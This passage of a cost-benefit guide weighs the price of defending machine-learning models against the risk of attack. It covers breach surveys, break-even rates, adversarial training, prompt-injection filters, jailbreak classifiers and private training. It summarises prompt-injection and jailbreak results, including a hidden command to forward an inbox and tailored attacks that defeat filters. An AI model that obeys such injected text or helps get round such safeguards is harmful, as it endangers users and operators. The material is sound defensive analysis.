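With five cases among 139 people, sampling error alone allows a true share from about 1% to 8%. The question also did not specify a time period. If a typical respondent had worked with models for four years, 3.6% would be slightly less than 1% a year. Respondents expected a higher rate than this. When Grosse and colleagues asked about the next 12 months, 17.2% rated the likelihood of an attack high or very high, while about half rated it low or very low.

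The researchers found no link between having encountered a circumvention and an organisation's industry, its size or how long it had used models. They could easily have missed a real link, because they had only 24 positive answers and few of those concerned models. They also did not test whether private training data or outside access made a circumvention more likely, so the survey neither supports nor contradicts Raff and colleagues on those points.

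A survey respondent who reports no attacks may not have noticed one. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. None monitored a model for attacks, only one had tested a model for weaknesses to them, and nearly half had never heard of the subject. One worked for a company that let clients query its models directly, yet thought an evasion attack would require breaking into the company's internal systems. The sample is small, and Mink and colleagues do not claim it represents the profession, but people like these would answer no in a survey whether or not an attack had taken place.

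### What breach surveys count

The largest recent surveys come from a yearly study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute carries out and IBM sponsors. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) draws on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach, and another 8% were unsure. A year later, IBM (2026) reported that more than 20% of 602 newly recruited organisations had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the figure at 21%.

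Every organisation in the study had already suffered a breach, so neither figure is an ordinary company's chance of such an incident. A company can estimate its yearly probability of one by multiplying the figure by its own yearly chance of a breach of this size. With a hypothetical 10% chance of a breach, 21% would become 2.1%.

Even that figure is too high for attacks on the model itself. About 78 organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, and each could name more than one type.

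| Type of AI incident in the 2025 report | Share of the 78 organisations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, including connected apps, interfaces and plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

The last four types are attacks on a model. Between 3% and 10% of all 600 organisations reported at least one of them, depending on how much the answers overlap. With a 10% yearly chance of a breach, that gives a probability of 0.3% to 1% a year. Grosse and colleagues' survey found a similar figure, slightly less than 1%. These two crude estimates are why ten companies in 1,000 is near the middle of the medium range.

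Both estimates count only successful attacks that somebody noticed, so they are likely to understate q, which includes failed attempts. IBM also recruits organisations instead of sampling them at random, interviews a different set each year, and lists "nonstatistical results" among the study's limitations. Much of the rise from 13% to 21% may come from the spread of AI, which had led IBM to predict more such incidents in 2025. The rise does not show that any particular model has become more likely to be attacked.

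Most events that companies call AI incidents involve no attack on a model. In the 2026 study, the most common causes of breaches targeting AI were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%), and a robust model would not have prevented either. IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also reports that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems.

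The 2025 study also included the question "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. Of the respondents, 20% said yes and 11% were unsure. An organization might well answer yes because an employee pasted a customer list into an unapproved chatbot, even though nobody attacked anything. IBM also counts breaches in which the attacker used AI. These made up 16% of breaches in 2025 and, on a slightly different basis, a quarter of malicious breaches in 2026, mostly through deepfake impersonation and AI-assisted malware. Such attacks threaten every company, including those with no model to defend.

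### Why incident catalogues give no rate

Most of the known cases are in MITRE ATLAS, which uses them to illustrate attack techniques, and the AI Incident Database, which also lists failures that involved no attacker. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues argued for a catalogue in which researchers would register every new type of attack on models so that security teams could prepare. Laboratory demonstrations are as useful as crimes for that purpose, but they don't help estimate how often criminals attack.

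Raff and colleagues count an attack as real only if the victim was outside academia and the attacker intended harm, and they found that reported cases often fail this test. They gave reasons to doubt each of their eight cases. In some, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal. In others, academics had carried out the attack, or an outsider had reported the flaw to the company and no criminal was known to have used it. They also found no example of poisoning by an attacker with little knowledge of the model, but this is partly because they had already left out Tay.

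Even a list of only crimes would not give an attack rate, because nobody knows how many models were at risk. Suppose the list records eight attacks over five years. The yearly rate would be 0.16% per company if 1,000 companies had models at risk, and 0.0016% if 100,000 did. If victims noticed and published only one attack in fifty, both rates would be fifty times higher. The eight cases are therefore compatible with any yearly rate from 0.0016% to 8%. Mink and colleagues likewise warn that public reports may understate the number of attacks, which are difficult to detect.

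The catalogues are more useful for choosing the rating. A researcher's demonstration of an attack on a comparable system is a good reason to move from low to medium, and several criminal attacks on such systems would justify a high rating.

### Checking predictions at random

A company can measure p on its own model. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions even where nobody fears an attack, which they note puts a probabilistic upper bound on the attack rate. They do not calculate the bound, but a short probability calculation gives it.

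If a share p of predictions are attacks, the chance that n random checks will contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest attack rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 checks without an attack, the rate is therefore below about 1%, and after 3,000 it is below about 0.1%. The next table applies this to the break-even rates for a model with 95% accuracy and a three-point accuracy penalty, before any premium. It assumes one check costs $20 of an employee's time.

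| Cost of a successful attack, as a multiple of an ordinary error | Break-even attack rate | Clean checks needed to rule it out | Cost of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 94 | $1,900 |
| 5 | 0.65% | 460 | $9,200 |
| 20 | 0.16% | 1,850 | $37,000 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 9,200 | $184,000 |

The third row applies to the lender. The checks would cost $37,000, far less than the $1.5 million a year that the robust model's extra mistakes would cost.

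The lender is likely to find no attacks only if the true rate is well below the break-even rate. Even at half the break-even rate, 1,850 checks would include no attacks only about 22% of the time. If the lender found two attacks, the best estimate would be 0.11%, but a rate as high as 0.34% would still be plausible at the same confidence. The ordinary model is about $500,000 a year cheaper at 0.11%, but the robust one is about $1.6 million a year cheaper at 0.34%, so more checks would easily be worth their cost.

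The ceiling covers only attacks that the checker can recognise. If the checker misses half of them, the lender needs 3,700 clean checks instead of 1,850 for the same ceiling. A fraudulent loan application may look honest until the borrower disappears, so the lender should sample loans old enough for the outcome to be clear. That makes the result more reliable but several months out of date.

Checking individual predictions is nearly useless against model theft, because each of the thief's queries can look like a legitimate customer's. An account's pattern of use reveals more. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation customer who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs, none of which includes French.

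Attacks also come in bursts. A fraud ring might send the lender 163 applications in one week and then move on, and an audit of the other 51 weeks would find nothing. Spreading the checks at random over the whole year solves this problem for that year, but a ring could still arrive the next year, so a company in an exposed field should keep checking.

By the same formula, a clean history proves little about rare events. A company that has had no thefts in three years can rule out only a yearly probability above about 63%. If 50 similar companies pooled their records and none had had a theft in that time, they would have 150 company-years of data and could rule out a yearly probability above about 2%. This again assumes that they would have noticed a theft.

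### What a successful attack costs

For fraud, c_a starts with the money taken. The lender's $10,000 might consist of $9,000 it lends and never recovers, $700 of investigators' time and $300 in legal fees. The lender should average its losses over all successful frauds, including those where it recovers some of the money, and leave out costs it would have paid anyway.

The cost of a personal data leak is harder to estimate. The IBM study divides the costs into four groups: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people and regulators, helping victims and paying fines, and losing business. The average breach cost $4.99 million in the 2026 study, up from $4.44 million a year earlier. Detection, investigation and lost business made up 63% of the 2026 average. The average in the United States was $11.5 million, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*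 (2026).

In the 2025 study, 32% of breaches led to a fine and a quarter of those fines exceeded $250,000, so only about one breach in twelve led to a fine of that size. The top band of fines has no upper limit, so these figures don't show how large the biggest fines were.

A company should adjust the $4.99 million figure before using it as c_a for its model. The 2025 average covers breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and an attacker who extracts a few dozen records from a model does much less damage than one who copies a database. The study's cost of $160 per customer record allows a rough adjustment, which puts a leak of 10,000 customer records at about $1.6 million. This method fails for very small and very large leaks. Fifty records come to only $8,000, which would hardly pay for a lawyer and an investigator, and IBM warns against applying the per-record figure to breaches of millions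 of records.

IBM also gives average costs for attacks on AI. In 2025, breaches that targeted a company's AI cost an average of $4.46 million, almost exactly the average for all breaches. In 2026, the two most expensive types of AI incident were model inversion, at an average of $6.07 million per breach, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. If inversion was as common as in 2025, its average comes from only about 30 organisations. The figures also cover the whole breach, and the attack on the model may have been only a small part of it.

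Some of the harm falls on people the company never compensates. If a hospital's model reveals a diagnosis, the patient may lose a job or spend months dealing with the consequences. Suppose a leak costs the hospital $200,000 and does $500 of uncompensated harm to each of 1,000 patients. The $25,000 protection, which stops half of otherwise successful attempts, breaks even at a 25% annual probability of a leak if the hospital counts only its own loss, and at about 7% if it also counts the patients' losses. The hospital should work out both figures, since regulators and patients will judge it by the second.

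Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, builds this gap into a model of a firm that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security. The firm's expected loss from a breach is

α/(α + d) · λαθ

where α is the extent of its AI use, d its security spending, θ the capability of the AI and λ the severity of a breach. The fraction is the probability of a breach and the rest is the damage. If the firm doubles both its use of AI and its security spending, the probability stays the same and the damage doubles. Harm to outsiders makes λ higher for society than for the firm, so a level of AI use that suits the firm may be too high for everyone else.

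In Choi's model, more capable AI does more damage only because firms with weak controls give it wider access to data and more authority to act. Choi assumes that firms behave this way and does not measure it. The value of c_a depends on what the system can reach, so a company estimating its loss has to estimate c_a again whenever it connects the model to another database or lets it take a new kind of action.

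### Rare large losses

An average from past incidents can be badly wrong if a few losses are enormous. Suppose that out of 100 successful attacks, 90 cost $20,000 each, nine cost $500,000 each and one costs $50 million. The average is $563,000, but nearly nine-tenths of the total comes from a single attack. A random survey of 30 of these attacks would miss the largest one 70% of the time. Without it, the average would be about $64,000, or a ninth of the true figure. The IBM study deliberately excludes very large breaches, so its average leaves out losses of this kind.

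A company should estimate a small, a typical and a very large loss separately. Suppose a company sells software to hospitals and has trained a model on their patients' records. It rates the likelihood of data extraction as medium and considers yearly probabilities of 0.2%, 1% and 5%. A leak might cost $200,000 if a researcher reported it quietly, $2 million if the company had to notify thousands of patients, or $20 million if its largest customers left. Protection costs $25,000 a year and stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, so it pays when the yearly probability times the loss exceeds $50,000.

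| Yearly probability | Loss of $200,000 | Loss of $2 million | Loss of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $400 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

The middle of the table gives $20,000, which suggests that the protection is not worth buying, but multiplying the two middle estimates ignores how lopsided both ranges are. If the company gives the middle probability a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each, the average probability is 1.8%. If it thinks that a leak has a 5% chance of costing $20 million and is otherwise equally likely to cost either of the smaller amounts, the average loss is about $2 million. The expected loss is about $37,000 a year, still too low to justify the protection. Raising the chance of the largest loss to 10% increases the average loss to about $3 million and the expected loss to about $54,000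 a year, which makes the protection worth buying.

The company would learn more from reading its hospital contracts than from another survey of attacks. If the contracts let a customer leave immediately after any leak of patient data, the 5% estimate is probably too low.

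## What robustness costs and how much protection it buys

The remaining numbers in the break-even rule depend on which defence a company chooses: the accuracy penalty z, the premium D, and the attack success rates without protection (s0) and with it (s1). Researchers have measured them for adversarial training of classifiers, for safeguards such as filters that protect a language model from hostile text, and for differentially private training.

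### How much computation adversarial training needs

Ordinary training calculates one gradient per update, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors. Adversarial training also searches for the altered version of each example that most increases the model's error. The search takes small steps, and each step needs its own gradient to show how to change the input. With K steps, each update takes K + 1 gradient calculations. Madry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, so their robust network took about eight times as much computation to train as an ordinary network of the same size.

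That is far less than the 100 to over 1,000 times that Raff and colleagues give, and the multiple can be lower still. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used a single search step, which only doubles the computation of ordinary training. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified about 45% of attacked images correctly, close to the 45.8% that Madry and colleagues had reached.

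The higher multiples apply to attempts to set robustness records. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with a standard set of strong attacks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) produced one of its leading entries, and the paper's largest network correctly classified 93.3% of ordinary images and 70.7% of attacked ones. Training used ten search steps, about ten times as many images as Madry and colleagues used, and a network about six times as large. Multiplying 11 gradient calculations by ten and by six gives roughly 660 times the computation of Madry's ordinary network, not counting the computation needed to generate 50 million synthetic training images. Raff and colleagues are therefore right about the most robust models available, but a company that wants a moderately robust one can expect a multiple between two and about ten.

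The added cost of robust training depends on how much the ordinary model costs to train. If that is between $40 and $100,000, training with eight times the computation adds between $280 and $700,000, while training with 660 times the computation adds between about $26,000 and $66 million. A lender's model that learns from a table of 100,000 applications is near the bottom of the range, so the salaries of the people who build and test the robust version would probably make up most of the added cost.

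A robust network costs no more to run than an ordinary one of the same size. A robust network six times as large costs about six times as much per prediction, and this part of the added cost grows with the number of predictions.

### What classifiers lose and gain

The accuracy penalty has fallen considerably since Madry's network lost 7.9 points. Samsinger and colleagues list two other defences from those years. One reduced accuracy from 95.6% to 90.0%, and the other, which was randomised, reduced it from 88% to 80%. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached 93.7% on ordinary images and 73.7% on attacked ones, using a deeper network than the 2023 record holder. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they also estimate that people would classify only about 90% of such attacked images correctly, because the attack sometimes changes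 what an image appears to show.

These figures lower the break-even rate considerably. The 2024 network is only 1.5 points less accurate than Madry's ordinary network, which reached 95.2%. That gap understates the penalty, because an ordinary network as large as the 2024 one would be more accurate than Madry's. The table therefore also shows a penalty of 3.3 points, which assumes that the larger ordinary network would be 97% accurate. As before, the table assumes that every attack fools the ordinary network, and it leaves out the premium.

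| Robust network | Accuracy penalty | Attacked images it gets right | Break-even rate, equal costs | Break-even rate, attack costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 7.9 points | 45.8% | 14.7% | 0.9% |
| 2024 network, against Madry's ordinary one | 1.5 points | 73.7% | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 2024 network, against an ordinary one at 97% | 3.3 points | 73.7% | 4.3% | 0.22% |

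The 17% rate that Samsinger and colleagues give was roughly right for the network they studied, but it is about four times too high for the best networks since. A company can use the lower rates only if it can afford hundreds of times the computation and its problem resembles CIFAR-10, with tiny images, few classes and attacks that make barely visible changes.

### Whether better hardware buys robustness

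In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, Meyers (2025) asks how much robustness a given amount of money buys. The thesis uses survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering that estimates how long a patient or a machine part will last under given conditions. Meyers applies it to an image classifier, which fails when an attack changes its answer.

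In one study, Meyers and his co-authors trained one type of network on three sets of small images, using three kinds of graphics processor rented from Google. For each combination of image set and processor, they ran 1,000 trials, varying settings such as the number of training rounds, and attacked 100 images in each trial. The most expensive processor, Nvidia's V100, cost $2.55 an hour. The cheapest, the L4, cost $0.81 an hour, and Nvidia markets it for running trained models rather than training them.

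Networks trained on the L4 lasted 20% longer under attack than those trained on the V100, and Meyers puts the cost saving at 75%. The true saving was probably smaller, because the hourly prices differ by only 68% and training took longer on the L4. Longer training did not noticeably improve survival. A related study in the thesis found that deeper networks lasted slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to produce each answer, which slows down an attacker who has to wait for the answers.

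The advice to avoid expensive hardware is sound, but the 20% is worth very little in the break-even rule. Attacks reduced the networks' accuracy to about the level of random guessing, whichever processor had trained them. An attack that succeeds nearly every time does the same damage if it takes a few thousandths of a second longer. The study also didn't include adversarial training, so it can't show whether that defence is good value.

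The thesis also proposes discarding any model that costs more to train than to attack, counted per image. Almost all the networks are doubtful by that standard, since an attack that costs pennies can defeat a model that costs several dollars to train. Cryptographers judge ciphers in a similar way. The comparison is less useful to a company, because it trains a model once and then earns money from it on every legitimate input.

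### Filtering text before a language model reads it

Most companies rent their large language model from a provider and cannot change its parameters, so they can't retrain it to resist attacks. They can put a safeguard around it. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a small language model that filters each piece of outside text before it reaches the main model. The filter also receives the user's request. It deletes instructions that don't belong to the task and passes on the rest, so it should keep a to-do list in an email but delete a hidden command to forward the inbox.

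The researchers trained the filter on 19,000 ordinary pairs of requests and texts. They inserted an instruction from another pair into each text and taught the filter to return the original text. They then tested it on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an AI agent uses email, files and other tools to complete 97 tasks. The main model was GPT-4o, which is now two years old. The table compares the filter with several alternatives. The last column shows attacks that the researchers' colleagues tailored to each defence, and a dash means there was no such test.

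| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Success of the best standard attack | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Repeating the user's request after each outside text | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| Marking where outside text begins and ends | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
| PromptGuard, a detector that blocks suspicious text | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| DataSentinel, another detector | 36.6% | 36.7% | – |
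| Letting the agent use only tools it chose in advance | 68.0% | 6.9% | – |
| PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4.1 to find injections | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

DataFilter costs little to run. Wang and colleagues estimate from published prices that it raises the cost of a task by 1.0% with GPT-4o and 3.7% with GPT-5.1, which is less than 0.05 cents per task with either model. Tasks take 17.5% longer with GPT-4o and 4.0% longer with GPT-5.1, or about half a second in both cases. The company also has to pay a developer to fit the filter into its system. The filter works badly when the user's request is buried in a long set of instructions, so the developer has to extract the request first.

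The loss of two percentage points is uncertain because it amounts to two tasks out of 97. GPT-4o gives slightly different answers each time, so another run could remove the difference or double it. A company should measure z on several hundred of its own tasks, since even a small z can matter more than the filter's running cost.

Suppose an assistant handles a million tasks a year. A failed task costs $2 of an employee's time, and a successful injection costs $10,000. A two-point loss in task success means 20,000 more failures, or $40,000, and running the filter costs about $500. On the standard attacks, the filter lowers the attack success rate by 41.3 points and saves an average of $4,130 per attack, so it breaks even at about ten attacks a year. If the true loss were zero, one attack a year would justify the filter. DataSentinel would cause 448,000 extra failures, costing $896,000, and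 would save only $580 per attack, so it would need more than 1,500 attacks a year to break even.

Attacks also interfere with users' tasks, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Under one of the strongest standard attacks, GPT-4o completed 45.8% of users' tasks with no defence and 72.4% with DataFilter. The value of finishing those tasks belongs in c_a.

### Text that a safeguard leaves out

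A model can resist an injected instruction by treating it as ordinary text or by leaving it out. Tests that count only successful attacks score both the same, but a translator that drops every sentence resembling a command would omit the instructions from a user manual. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 examples that distinguish the two. In one, the user wants a list of all the universities in a text, and the inserted sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that follows the inserted instruction answers "California". One that treats it as text includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

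One study scored 48 combinations of models, defences and settings on security and fidelity. Security is the share of cases in which the model didn't obey an inserted sentence, and fidelity is the share in which it didn't omit that sentence. No combination did well on both. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. SecAlign, a defence that retrains a model to prefer the user's instructions, raised Llama's security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Companies that rent a model face the same tradeoff, but the provider has already chosen the balance. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, while GPT-5.4 Mini had 61.6% security and 89.9% fidelity.

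Two defences with nearly equal security can differ greatly in how much they reduce the model's usefulness. With Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign and DefensiveTokens both reduced the share of inserted instructions that the model obeyed from 49.1% to below 2%. The model left out the inserted text in 7.7% of cases without a defence, 26.1% with SecAlign and 53.7% with DefensiveTokens.

These losses can't be used directly as z, because every test example contained an inserted instruction and most real inputs don't. If one document in ten contained a sentence that looked like a command, SecAlign's loss of 25.5 points on the larger Llama model would average about 2.6 points across all documents. The share of such documents would be close to zero for weather reports and close to 100% for repair manuals. This adjustment assumes that a safeguard treats a harmless instruction in a manual the same way as the planted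 sentences.

Part of the loss comes from how developers train the defences. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of the small Llama model further on 2,894 pairs of answers, ranking an answer that processed the inserted text above one that ignored it, and both above one that obeyed it. On document editing, which they had kept out of the training, the share of inserted text that the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed fewer than 1% of the instructions. This penalty may therefore shrink as developers start to measure it. Letting models reason more before answering, at the highest setting, added an average of 12.6 points of security but took away 0.9 points of fidelity, and the company pays for the extra tokens.

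How much a safeguard should leave out depends on what it protects. Let C_fid be the cost of dropping a harmless passage and C_sec the cost of obeying a malicious one. If a suspicious passage is malicious with probability α, dropping it costs (1 − α)·C_fid on average and keeping it costs α·C_sec. Dropping is cheaper when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

A payments agent that would lose $5 by dropping a harmless sentence and $10,000 by obeying a malicious one should drop any sentence with more than a 0.05% chance of being malicious. A translation service might lose $2,000 by leaving a clause out of a contract but only $50 by redoing a page that an injection had garbled, so it should drop a sentence only when that chance exceeds about 98%. A safeguard with one fixed threshold would serve at least one of these companies badly.

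### Refusals and computing costs

Some safeguards refuse a request altogether. Anthropic has reported the drawbacks of one that is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The jailbreaks in this case seek help with chemical weapons and similar dangers. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears.

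The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests, or 3,800 more per million.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a check that needs very little computation, partly because it reuses some of the main model's calculations. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier that needs more. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a version that ran the second classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. The classifiers cover a narrow set of topics, so a company that blocks a broader category, such as all requests for discounts, would probably refuse more honest customers.

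Refusals, lost tasks and omitted sentences are all forms of z, but they are hard to compare. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers on AI agents. They found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens, and that no single strategy did well on all of protection, cost, coverage and ease of scaling up. They warn that nobody can rank two defences against injection from the published numbers, because they come from different tests and use different measures. Three-quarters of the 124 benchmarks they counted in papers about attacks appear in only one paper.

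The term "attack success rate" has several meanings. In one set of tests, web agents began to follow an injected instruction in up to 85.7% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 16.7%. The completion rate is the right one for s0, because a company loses money when an attack is completed. Using the higher rate would make a safeguard look about five times as valuable as it is. Shahriar and colleagues found that 66 of 86 papers on threats reported a success rate as their main result, but only 19 of those 66 reported how much useful work the agent did under the same attack. A company comparing two products will therefore usually have to run both on its own tasks.

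### What privacy costs in accuracy

With differentially private training, any one record can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller privacy budget ε requires more noise, which improves protection but makes the model less accurate.

The privacy budget ε limits membership inference. An attacker who sees the model and has to decide which of two records was in the training set will choose correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. That is 62% for a budget of 0.5, 88% for a budget of 2 and 99.97% for a budget of 8. If the attacker can tolerate only one false alarm in every 1,000 records that weren't used in training, they can identify at most 0.74% of the records that were with a budget of 2. With a budget of 8, there is almost no limit.

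De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, measured how much accuracy private training loses on images. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 8 was 81.4% accurate, about 14 points below Madry's ordinary network. The loss was much smaller when they started from a network already trained on a huge collection of other images and used the private method only for the final training on ImageNet. That network reached 86.7% with a budget of 8, 4.3 points below the best ordinary result at the time, and 83.8% with a budget of 0.5. The guarantee covers only the images in the final stage, so this approach suits a company that adapts a public model to its own private records.

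Language models lose more when the privacy guarantee covers all of their training. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with a privacy budget of 2. It got about 11% of questions right on a trivia test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On difficult school science questions the figures were about 26% and 38%. Google considered it about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its researchers found that private training works best with a smaller model and much larger batches than usual, because the noise matters less in a large batch. A company with a fixed computing budget therefore has to train a smaller model, in addition to accepting the effects of the noise.

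Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and found no sign that the model had memorized the rest. But the formal privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each person or fact, so a phone number that appears in many documents gets much less protection. If a record appears in ten sequences, its privacy budget rises from 2 to 20, which allows the record to change the probability of an output by a factor of almost 500 million.

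The privacy guarantee can't show how much protection a company gains, because it limits the attack's success rate against the protected model (s1) but not its success rate against an unprotected one (s0). With a privacy budget of 2, an attacker can choose the right record at most 88% of the time, yet Hayes and colleagues managed less than 70% against ordinary, unprotected language models. Private training surely made VaultGemma safer, but the company would need a test to know by how much. It could run an audit with planted records on one version trained with the protection and one trained without.

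The earlier example of differential privacy assumed a loss of one percentage point of accuracy, for a total cost of $25,000 a year and a break-even leak probability of 2.5%. A loss of 4.3 points would raise the cost to $41,500 and the break-even probability to about 4.2%, near the top of the medium range. A loss of 14 points would raise them to $90,000 and 9%. Private training is therefore easiest to justify when a model starts from public data, or when an ordinary error costs almost nothing.

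### Why published protection is usually too high

Defenders mostly test against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works. Hermon and colleagues used fixed instructions throughout and left adapted attacks to later work, so SecAlign's 99.3% security was measured only against attacks that did not adapt to it. The same limit applies to the 4.4% attack success rate for Constitutional Classifiers. When Anthropic invited the public to break a version of them in February 2025, 339 people took part over about a week, and four got through all eight levels of the challenge.

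DataFilter let through about 1% of the best standard attacks on AgentDojo but 83% of the tailored ones. It still did better than its rivals against the tailored attacks, but the difference between s0 and s1 shrank from 41.3 points to 17. So for the assistant that handles a million tasks, the number of attacks needed to justify the filter rises from 10 to 24.

Using only the tailored figure would be too pessimistic, at least at first. Wang and colleagues note that the tailored attacks assume full knowledge of the system and its defences, which few attackers have, and most injections on the web are generic. A company can weight the two figures by the attacks it expects. If half the attacks were tailored, the average gain would be about 29 points and the assistant would break even at 14 attacks a year. The tailored share will probably grow after the filter goes in, because the attackers it defeats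 either leave or adapt. Anyone can also download DataFilter and practise against it in private.

The overstatement matters most when the decision is close, or when a company gives an assistant more access to files and money because of a high score. The added access raises c_a immediately, while s1 may be far higher than advertised.

### The three kinds of defence compared

The table gives starting values for the break-even rule. Its figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

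| Defence | Accuracy penalty z | Extra cost | Measured protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of image classifiers | 1.5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 | 2 to 11 times the training computation for the same network, and several hundred times for the best results | Attack success falls from about 100% to between 26% and 54%, for tiny changes to pixels only |
| Filter for outside text (Wang and colleagues) | About 2 points of completed tasks | 1.0% to 3.7% more money and 4.0% to 17.5% more time per task | From 42.5% to 1.2% for standard attacks; from 100% to 83% for tailored ones |
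| Retraining a language model with SecAlign (Hermon and colleagues) | 18 to 26 points more omitted text, but only where the text contains instructions | Retraining, which requires access to the parameters | From about 50% to 0.7%, for fixed attacks only |
| Constitutional Classifiers against jailbreaks | 0.38% more refusals in 2025; 0.05% of requests refused in 2026 | 23.7% more computation in 2025, much less in 2026 | From 86% to 4.4% for generated attacks |
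| Differentially private training | About 4 points when adapting a pretrained image model, 14 from scratch; 12 to 29 points on two tests of VaultGemma | Larger batches and more computation per example | No memorised passages found in VaultGemma; the formal limit is useful only for small budgets |

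## Cheaper controls, accepting the risk, insuring it or waiting

So far the break-even rule has compared a robust model with an unprotected ordinary model. Few companies face that choice, because a check outside the model often stops most attacks for less money. The robust model's benefit should then include only the attacks it stops that would have got past the check.

Suppose the lender verifies each applicant's identity for $3, and 1% of honest applicants give up, each costing it $100 in lost profit. The check costs about $400,000 a year. If it stops 80% of frauds, it saves $8,000 per attempt and breaks even at 50 attempts a year. Adding the robust model would help only with the remaining 20%. If the model still stopped 92% of those, it would save a further $1,840 per attempt, and its break-even point would rise from 163 attempts a year to about 810. Between 50 and 810 attempts, the lender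 does best with the check alone. The upper figure is probably too low, because fraudsters who can beat an identity check are likely to be better than average at fooling the model.

### Six controls outside the model

| Control | What it lowers | What it costs users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing training data and labels | s0 for poisoning | Nothing | The attacker corrupts the data before the company signs it, or steals the key |
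| Verified sign-up | p and q | Extra steps, which drive some customers away | False accounts, stolen cards and resellers |
| Query limits | s0 for evasion by trial and error, and for theft | Heavy users run into the limit | The attacker spreads the queries over many accounts |
| Fixed rules beside the model | s0 and c_a | Unusual but honest requests have to wait for a person | Attackers learn the rule and stay just inside it |
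| Frequent retraining | s0 for evasion | Decisions change from one version to the next | Attacks that work on similar models still work |
| Narrow permissions | s0 and c_a for prompt injection | An AI agent fails some tasks | The attacker misuses a tool that the task really needs |

A digital signature is a code that a company computes from a file with a secret key, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. Raff and colleagues recommend signing each training example together with its label. An attacker would then have to act before signing, either by submitting an altered image that labellers still label correctly, which takes a stronger attack, or by getting hired as a labeller. Both routes affect only new data, so the company can go back to an older version. Signing suits a company that trains on records it has checked. It would not have protected Tay, because Microsoft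 would have signed the poisoned data itself.

Verified sign-up works if getting in is harder or riskier than attacking the model. One of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues reviewed is an attack on a system that recognises people by voice. Researchers played a crafted sound while someone spoke, and the system accepted the wrong speaker. The attack seems to need a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone, and Raff and colleagues point out that accepting calls only from phone numbers registered in advance would defeat it. But attackers can get around sign-up by buying identities. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used some 24,000 false accounts.

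Query limits are less effective when an attacker can easily sign up for more accounts. The fraudster with a 5% chance per attempt had about a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. A limit of three attempts per card cuts that to 14%, but a fraudster with 17 cards can still make 51 attempts. A company can also return less information. Raff and colleagues suggest that a facial recognition service should answer only "match" or "no match", which stops an attacker from seeing whether a small change helped. This also takes confidence scores away from honest customers who use them to pick out doubtful cases.

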